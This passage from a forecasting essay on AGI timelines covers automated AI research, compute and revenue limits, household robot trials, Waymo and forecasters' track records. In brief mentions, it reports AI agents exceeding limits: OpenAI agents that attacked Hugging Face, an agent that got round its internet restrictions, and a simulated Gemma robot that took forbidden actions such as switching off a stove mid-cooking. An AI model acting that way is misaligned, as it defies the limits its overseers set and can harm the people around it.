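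| Research needed for the next doubling | Output doubles | Output rises 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| 2.5 times as much | 1.25 | 1.79 |

In the middle row, the shortage of chips alone decides whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. METR's later finding is compatible with this, because a company can be in the lower rows of the table and still work twice as fast as it did before it had good agents. METR doesn't directly address whether the feedback can sustain itself, but it saw no strong diminishing returns, and no sign that a lack of ideas, data, training compute or chips for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it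 got more information. Even if METR is right, the lack of an obvious bottleneck doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

The economists Imas and Garicano note that spending is rising, so faster progress may simply mean that a company is buying more research. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses this possibility, because a company also spends money on staff, experiments and running its agents.

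Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips, which help to make better AI. This feedback loop could speed up progress even if software feedback is weak, but it depends on customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, which is less than the company has to pay under its commitments in the year to September 2027. Those payments total $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

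Investors' money gives Anthropic time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion. But *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. If growth fell to 5% a quarter, the company would soon have to choose between borrowing more and buying fewer chips.

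### What could slow progress

A shortage of processors, electricity, or the memory chips that hold a model while it runs would limit researchers to fewer experiments and smaller training runs. To avoid this, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which helped turn a profit into a loss. The Financial Times also reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify it.

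In the hypothetical company where chips provide half of the progress, halving their contribution would stretch a two-year wait to 32 months, and the lost experiments would add to the delay. Data centres and power plants take years to build, so companies have already arranged much of the capacity they will use in 2027. A forecaster who learned of a coming shortage should therefore change their forecast for 2029 and later more than their forecast for next year.

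Predicting when such limits will take effect is hard. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the growth of time horizons at tenfold a year, and its best guess was that this growth would slow in 2026 and 2027. In November 2026, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

The time experiments take matters most for the earliest dates at which general intelligence could arrive. Anthropic's last three internal models finished training roughly six weeks apart. If general intelligence requires ten more generations and each has to build on the one before, that would take about 14 months at the same rate, however clever the automated researchers are. It could take less time, because runs can overlap and some improvements don't need a new model. Still, this is a reason to put less probability on general intelligence arriving in the next few months, though not to change a median forecast of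 2030.

Companies can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026, but pauses this short move a forecast by weeks at most. After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, yet it finished two more internal models between August and October.

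A longer slowdown would have to include several companies. If the leading company stopped for a year and its closest rival was four months behind, the first general intelligence would be delayed by only about four months. If every leading company worked at half speed for that year, it would be delayed by six months.

Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down alone and that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself. A coordinated slowdown therefore deserves some weight in a forecast, but statements of support are weak evidence that one will happen.

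### Measurements over the next year

METR, or another outside group with the same access, could repeat the study in October 2027. If AI is accelerating its own development, Anthropic's index should by then be rising clearly faster than 1.9 times the old rate, perhaps at three times that old rate or more. A rate still near 1.9 times would suggest a one-time speedup that lasted. If the index fell back towards its old rate, Ord's explanation, a jump from one large training run, would look more likely. The testers would need harder tasks, because the best models are nearing the maximum score on the current ones.

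If agents caused the acceleration at Anthropic, other developers with equally good agents should speed up too, and those with weaker ones should lag. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. The extrapolation will have failed if Claude's share, which was 26% in August 2026, is still below half at the end of 2027.

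The most informative test would be an experiment inside a company. For two months, a randomly chosen half of its research teams would use the newest internal model, and the other half would use a model from a year earlier. All the teams would get the same number of chips. The company would then train small models with each team's improvements and compare the results. Assigning whole teams would avoid the selection problem in METR's second experiment with programmers, some of whom were reluctant to work without AI (METR, 2026).

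For general intelligence, the same comparison should include work that AI companies don't train on heavily. Suppose coding scores rose three times as fast as in 2024, but agents' accuracy on a small firm's month-end accounts improved at the same rate as before. AI would then be speeding up its own development without bringing general intelligence that works in the real world much closer.

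## Physical work

An AI agent can keep a firm's accounts through a computer, but it can't load the firm's van. Whether general intelligence includes physical work depends on the definition, and which definition a forecaster chooses can change the forecast by years.

### Which definitions need a body

An AI without a body could meet most of the definitions that forecasters use, including Legg's minimal AGI, Morris and colleagues' levels and the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But OpenAI's Charter and the survey question about automating all occupations cover physical jobs as well. The forecasting site Metaculus includes one physical task, assembling a model car, in its question on general AI.

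The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. By this rough measure of how much work needs only a computer, an AI without a body couldn't do most jobs from start to finish, however intelligent it was. It might still do most *tasks*, since nurses and site managers also write reports. A definition of general intelligence that covers all occupations would also include the 63% of jobs that people can't do entirely from home.

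### Why physical skill is a separate problem

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning only recently.

Robots also have much less to learn from. Language models trained on text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move and how hard they grip. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of data from the kind of mobile robot it was testing, plus data from other robots and the web. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, collects videos that people around the world make of their daily activities, as its *Introducing Index* explains. According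 to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, the collection now grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. But video doesn't record how hard people grip what they are holding.

Practice is also slow. A computer can test a thousand bug fixes at once, while a robot learning to make beds needs several minutes for each attempt, and someone has to unmake the bed before the next one. Simulation is faster but less accurate when objects touch, slip and bend. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives this inaccuracy as one reason why robots are much better at getting around than at handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but it will miss a glass if its reach is off by that much.

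Some mistakes are also permanent. In a November test of nine language models controlling a simulated humanoid, the testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

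### Demonstrations and measured trials

A company can film a robot many times and publish the best attempt. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, described what the company believed was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had ever completed on its own. Figure's September trial of its next model, Helix 2.5, is much more informative because the company reported how many attempts the robot made. The robot went into 30 homes it had never seen and tried to put about 15 toys in a basket, fold and put away towels, or make a bed. A partly made bed counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

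This and other results from 2026 and shortly before look like this:

| Robot model | Work | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Toys, towels and beds | 30 unseen homes | 56% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 | Many household tasks | Tasks not seen in training, or new to that robot | 60–80% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 | Laundry, espresso, boxes and others | Tasks seen in training | often over 90% |
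| Sunday's ACT-2 | Folding laundry | Unseen homes | 99.1% |
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins | One 24-hour run | 99.4% |

The companies measured all of these results themselves, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that nobody has peer-reviewed Figure's. The tests also differ too much to rank the robots. Sunday tested one chore, and News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that the company's robot can't yet vacuum, fasten zips or make coffee reliably. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in new homes, but only on three chores it had learned from data collected in other homes.

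*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot-control model on new kinds of work. The model could scoop rice into a cooker although nobody had collected data for that task. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those instructions to train it to do the job alone. They admit that it is hard to be sure what is new to a model trained on so much data. In another test, the model folded shirts on a type of robot that had never folded laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced people operating that robot by remote control.

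These tasks are short. The new cooking tasks took up to five minutes, and Physical Intelligence describes a memory system that allows tasks of more than ten minutes. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on software is about 40 hours. Longer tasks are harder for robots too. On the 120 simulated tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), every model did worse as the tasks got longer.

Testing in one place can also be misleading. *HomeLoop* (2026) put Google's Gemma model in charge of a robot in simulated homes. It passed 42% of 174 combinations of home and task, compared with the 60% expected from its results on the same tasks in the main test house. It also did things it wasn't allowed to do, which it had never done in the main house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

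For a business, how many times an hour a person has to step in can matter more than the success rate. Suppose a robot folds 40 shirts an hour and folds 99% of them correctly. If a remote worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after up to 75 robots. At a 56% success rate, the same person couldn't keep up with two robots. Companies seldom publish this number. Rivière and Denain give it for DYNA's 24-hour run, in which nobody stepped in and about five of the 850 napkins came out wrong. Elsewhere, people do step in. One customer of Physical Intelligence mentions its "remote intervention team", and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* says that buyers of 1X's home robot NEO can book a remote expert to supervise difficult chores.

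Robots already do useful, dependable work in places that people have arranged around them, but these places are very different from an unfamiliar kitchen. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed over 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot working behind extra safety barriers moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours.

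### Self-driving cars

Driving is the one difficult physical job that AI has taken from early demonstrations to a public service without a person in the vehicle:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon minivan steers itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, while people work the pedals |
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency |
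| 2005 | Five vehicles finish the next race |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Texas |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix |
| May 2024 | Waymo provides 50,000 paid rides a week |
| Early 2026 | Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week |

A driverless public service came 25 years after the minivan and 11 years after Google's project began. Growth was slow at first, but weekly rides then rose tenfold in under two years (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). By September 2026 the service was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1.53 million rides in California alone that month, though nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling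 Up*). In October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), but it still operates only inside areas it has chosen.

The safety record of Waymo's driverless cars looks good. A peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Such crashes are rare, so the margin of error was wide. Federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco has complained about stuck cars that police or firefighters had to deal with.

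### Each further nine

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving AI team for five years. In the October 2025 interview in which he predicted a decade of agents, he explained why demonstrations had misled people about self-driving cars. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. The first nine is enough for an exciting video, but in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before.

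His rule is consistent with the exponential trends in AI, because errors fall exponentially if each nine takes the same time. The dispute is over how long a nine takes and how many a job needs. Figure's robot would need about 2.6 more nines to get from 56% to 99.9%. It would reach 99.9% in spring 2029 at one nine a year, or in summer 2034 at one every three years.

Driving needs unusually many nines of reliability. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a car that made a fatal mistake once in a million miles would be far too dangerous to sell, even though it would seem perfect to nearly everyone who rode in it. Making beds needs far fewer nines. A robot that leaves one bed in a hundred unmade is annoying, but nobody would keep it if it fell on a toddler that often. So a home robot may need two nines (99%) for its chores and seven for its safety.

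AI systems that do physical work resemble computer-based agents in one important way. Both succeed first in common situations, and their remaining failures come from thousands of rare ones that nobody thought to test. A firm's accounts contain rare cases too, just as a motorway occasionally has a mattress lying on it.

The comparison with self-driving cars fails in other ways. A programmer can undo an agent's bad edit in seconds and let it try again, so a coding agent is useful long before it is 99.9% reliable. A car that needs constant attention saves its driver little. Developers can also replay a million saved office tasks overnight to test a new model. These differences may explain why Karpathy's forecast for programming proved too pessimistic within two months. They apply less to work like payments and legal filings, where mistakes are hard to reverse. An agent that is consistent across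 domains must also be reliable enough in every one of them, while a car has only one job to learn.

### Whether advanced AI would solve robotics quickly

People who expect quick progress think that robots mainly lack intelligence, and that intelligence will soon be plentiful. Some recent results support them. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compared π0.5 with Pigey, a system that adds a layer for working out what the robot should do. π0.5 succeeded every time it was told to fetch "the doll", but failed every time it was told to fetch what a child sleeps with. Pigey succeeded with the second instruction in all five attempts, so the robot was already physically capable of the task. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment, in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Better control software, with no change of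 model, raised its successes from five out of ten to ten out of ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to four.

The shortage of data may ease too. Figure trained Helix 2.5 on human videos. A comparison model that had the same training on Helix's three chores, but had never seen the videos, succeeded only 8% of the time. Alex Gajewski, a founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

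The opposing view is that the time needed for hardware and trials limits progress. The same article says it is much easier to build a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a greasy kitchen. In Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for Apptronik, says that any humanoid entering a home in 2026 "won't get anything done". Even the best models still need adapting to each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, launched in October, in which customers upload data from their own robots and retrain the model on it.

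Safety trials probably add less delay than this view suggests. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours. The robots would have to work about 300,000 hours without seriously injuring anyone, by the same arithmetic as for the hospital's drug doses. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would complete that in five months, and a company with thousands of robots could repeat the trial in days after each major software update.

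Manufacturing could take longer. People can't do 63% of US jobs, or roughly 100 million, from home. Factories around the world installed just over 600,000 industrial robots last year, 11% more than the year before. At that rate of growth, it would take about 28 years to build 100 million robots. If output doubled every year, it would take between seven and eight. Output could conceivably grow that fast, because the world already makes some 90 million vehicles a year and a humanoid contains much less material than a car. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree also fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But even if a superintelligent AI designed the robots, the factories would still take time to build.

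A forecaster who expects AI to match experts at computer work in 2028 has good reason to expect capable robots within a few years of that, but not robots doing most physical jobs by 2030. The key test is how quickly robots' success rate in unfamiliar places rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. If Figure repeated its home test in September 2027, with 30 new homes and ten chores instead of three, and succeeded 95% of the time, the case for quick progress would be much stronger. If it succeeded 70% of the time, robots would look more like self-driving cars did in 2005, when they were still many years from wide use.

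## Forecasting panels and their record

Organizations that survey groups of forecasters ask about very different milestones, only some of which include physical work. Since late 2024, the groups' median dates for something like general intelligence have ranged from 2028 to 2098.

### Who was asked what

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at six leading AI conferences and journals. For its latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Metaculus lets anyone forecast,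 and about 1,800 people have answered each of its two AGI questions. Samotsvety is a small team of successful forecasters.

| Group and date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
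| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a very hard Turing test | 2041 (mean of eight answers) |

In the last row's test, judges try to tell the AI from a person who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) put the chance of an AI passing by 2030 at 31%. The eight members also each gave a date by which they thought an AI was 50% likely to pass, and these ranged from 2034 to 2060. The median is about 2038, three years earlier than the mean, because two members gave much later dates. A review by 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety's definition as the same as Metaculus', but only Metaculus' includes a physical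 task.

Forecasts can be much earlier when the definition is easier to meet. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll is small, and its respondents had seen five more months of progress than the institute's panel, so the definition explains only part of the difference from 2050.

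### What the panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for its panel as a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the human cost. A footnote gives a different definition, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The definition in the main text is much more specific, so it is probably closer to what the panelists read.

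The word "every" makes this definition harder to meet than real-world generality, which requires an AI to do only most human work. An AI that outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but was a mediocre diplomat would not meet it.

The event being forecast is also a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen some years after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with such questions before, and revised its first report on the panel after readers pointed out that a forecast of what panelists will say isn't a plain probability of the event (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*). For example, if every panelist thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2030, none will choose transformation when asked which outcome is most likely.

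The dates in the table are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

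The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, well above the roughly 20% chance they gave for AGI by 2039. These answers are consistent only if many experts think AI can transform society while still falling short in some occupations, which is plausible under such a strict definition of AGI.

No single date represents the experts well. In an earlier wave, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

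### The interval between two milestones

When a group forecasts both a weaker and a stronger milestone, the difference between its two medians gives a first idea of how long it expects between them:

| Forecasters | Weaker milestone | Stronger milestone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks: 2030 | AGI: 2050 | 20 years |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same: 2028 | AGI: 2047 | 19 years |
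| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: August 2028 | General AI: October 2032 | 4 years |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Every task: 2042 | Every occupation: 2098 | 56 years |

The first two rows come closest to the interval between dependable agents and general intelligence. But an agent that completes four in five long software tasks is far from consistent across domains. These forecasters would presumably expect consistent agents later, so the gap between consistent agents and AGI would be shorter than 19 or 20 years.

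The experts' weaker milestone may also arrive early. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon if that was 16 hours. At the same ratio, GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours would give an 80% horizon of nearly eight hours. The panel answered before Astra existed. If the experts now moved the weaker milestone to 2027 and kept AGI at 2050, the gap between the two dates would grow, though the same evidence might lead them to move both.

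Metaculus' four years measure something else. Each of its questions has four criteria, and one system has to meet all of them:

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Passes a text-only Turing test | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it |
| Scores 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns | Averages 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
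| Reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from instructions |

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the second question, quotes the Turing-test rule in detail. Language models already do well on exam questions and short programming problems, so the four years are probably due to the model car and the harder conversation. 80,000 Hours points out that the criteria for general AI leave out long projects and new scientific insights. An AI could meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs, while one that could do those jobs might fail because it lacked sufficiently dexterous robotic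 hands.

In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was December 2026. By July 2026, it was August 2028. AI improved a lot in those 19 months, yet the event stayed about two years away. The SAT rule may be partly responsible, since a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers. Forecasters may be predicting when somebody will build a system that satisfies the rules, or when Metaculus will decide to overlook them.

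The median forecast for the stronger question has been steadier. Between August 2025 and July 2026 it moved only three months, from July 2032 to October 2032, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

### Why subtracting medians can mislead

Even with perfect definitions, the difference between two medians isn't the median interval. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

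| Future | Consistent agents | General intelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2029 | 2045 | 16 years |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2029 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median dates are seven years apart, but the forecaster thinks a one-year interval is twice as likely as a long one. The three medians come from different futures, so the difference between two of them doesn't describe any of those futures. The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean interval, which is six years here. But forecasters who think an event may never happen can't give a mean date for it.

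It is better to ask about the interval directly, as Alexander did for his "diffusion gap", the delay before capable AI is widely used. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that it will be under three years. Organizers can also ask forecasters what they would expect if AI reached a particular level. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict effects on society given several hypothetical test results. A larger panel could answer a similar question about agents: if an agent can keep a small firm's books for a year without checks, how long until AI can do most human work?

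### Tasks and occupations

The 56-year difference in AI Impacts' survey makes no sense as an interval between machines being able to do all tasks and all occupations, because occupations are made up of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain it either, since both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. The difference was even larger in the 2023 survey, more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

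The researchers could contradict themselves as a group because different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey assigns people to versions of a question at random, so nobody had to give both dates and notice the conflict. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the occupations question went to more sceptical researchers.

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people might want humans to keep. That can't be the whole explanation, because the median respondent in the 2023 survey gave only a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2043, and that job has no such obstacle. The combined forecast for *every* task reached 50% by 2047. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short and well defined, and "occupation" to mean years of responsibility, colleagues and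 unexpected problems. If so, many researchers share the view that doing well at separate tasks is much easier than doing a job, although their answers are too inconsistent for us to estimate how many years apart the two are.

The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For example, if three researchers put their 50% dates at 2035, 2045 and 2150, their curves might give probabilities of 70%, 50% and 10% by 2045. The median 50% date is 2045, but the average probability by then is only 43%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later.

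AI Impacts otherwise uses fairly careful methods. It pays respondents, keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't especially attract people with strong views, and tests the questions by having people think aloud as they answer. About 10% of those invited replied in 2024. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

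### How earlier forecasts turned out

The surveyed researchers have moved the date by which they expect AI to be able to do every task earlier in each round, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and 2042. Forecasters who expect to move a date earlier next year should move it now. But one big surprise could explain most of the change, since 12 of the 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 the researchers also expected AI to take until around 2027 to write simple Python code, a much easier task, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

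Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. All the rows below come from his review except the first, which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported about its 2022 forecasting tournament:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
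| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Surveyed researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
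| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no large effect | No large effect |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

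Todd's review is informal. He chose the questions, and he had already argued publicly that AGI might come by 2030. The misses also aren't independent, and a dozen of them may come from a single mistake. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd says he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on every benchmark at once.

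He also admits that he misread how scores grow. When scores are well below the maximum, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expected the score to keep rising by two points a year, when it was actually doubling, would have fallen further behind with each new model.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do. In the 2022 tournament they expected it 14 years later, with a median of 2060 compared with the experts' 2046, though that tournament used a different definition (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

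### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts so far. Todd cites the August update by Lifland and colleagues, which estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the superintelligence that the scenario places in early 2028 would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But that calculation assumes the later part of the scenario is as realistic as the part that can already be checked. The early chapters mostly extend existing trends, while the later ones depend on automated research speeding itself up.

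The grade also depends on what one measures. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam found that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that agents complete dependably by a factor of more than 100.

Company leaders made the opposite mistake, predicting progress too early. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, which was clearly wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that September this was far from true of programmers in general, whatever the figure was at Anthropic. Still, AI took over a great deal of programming within the next year, so Todd's rule of reading "six months" as six to 18 months fits Amodei's prediction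 much better than Musk's. The difference is that Amodei's prediction concerned a particular kind of work. Few forecasts of general intelligence are old enough to grade, and many of those don't include a definition of it.

### What the misses imply for general intelligence

In Todd's review, forecasters' errors are largest for mathematics and tests, smaller for AI use, and absent for GDP and employment. This could mean that forecasters understand the economy better than they understand AI, or only that the economy changes slowly. People who expect general intelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 would both have predicted normal employment figures for 2026, so those figures aren't evidence for either view.

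Benchmark results are better evidence, though not as strong as they look. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that general intelligence will arrive by 2030. If it will, you would have given AI a 50% chance of nearly topping FrontierMath in 2026. If it won't, you expect slow progress everywhere and would have given AI only a 10% chance. When AI does nearly top FrontierMath, your 20% should rise to 56%.

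The remaining 80% could instead be split equally between slow progress everywhere and a third possibility, in which AI quickly masters checkable tasks but stays weak at ordinary jobs. If the result also had a 50% chance under this third possibility, your estimate of the chance of general intelligence by 2030 should rise only to 29%, and the third possibility becomes the most likely, at 59%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI would improve slowly at everything, but much weaker evidence against the view of people such as Naam, who accept the benchmark results and doubt that they carry over.

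The public seems to make a similar distinction. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures are 91% and over half. Workers may overrate how hard their jobs are, and many of those jobs are physical, while Anthropic's staff mostly do computer work, which is what AI does best. If by 2030 AI has made such a discovery but still can't do most of an ordinary office worker's job, the public will have been right to treat the two as separate forecasts.
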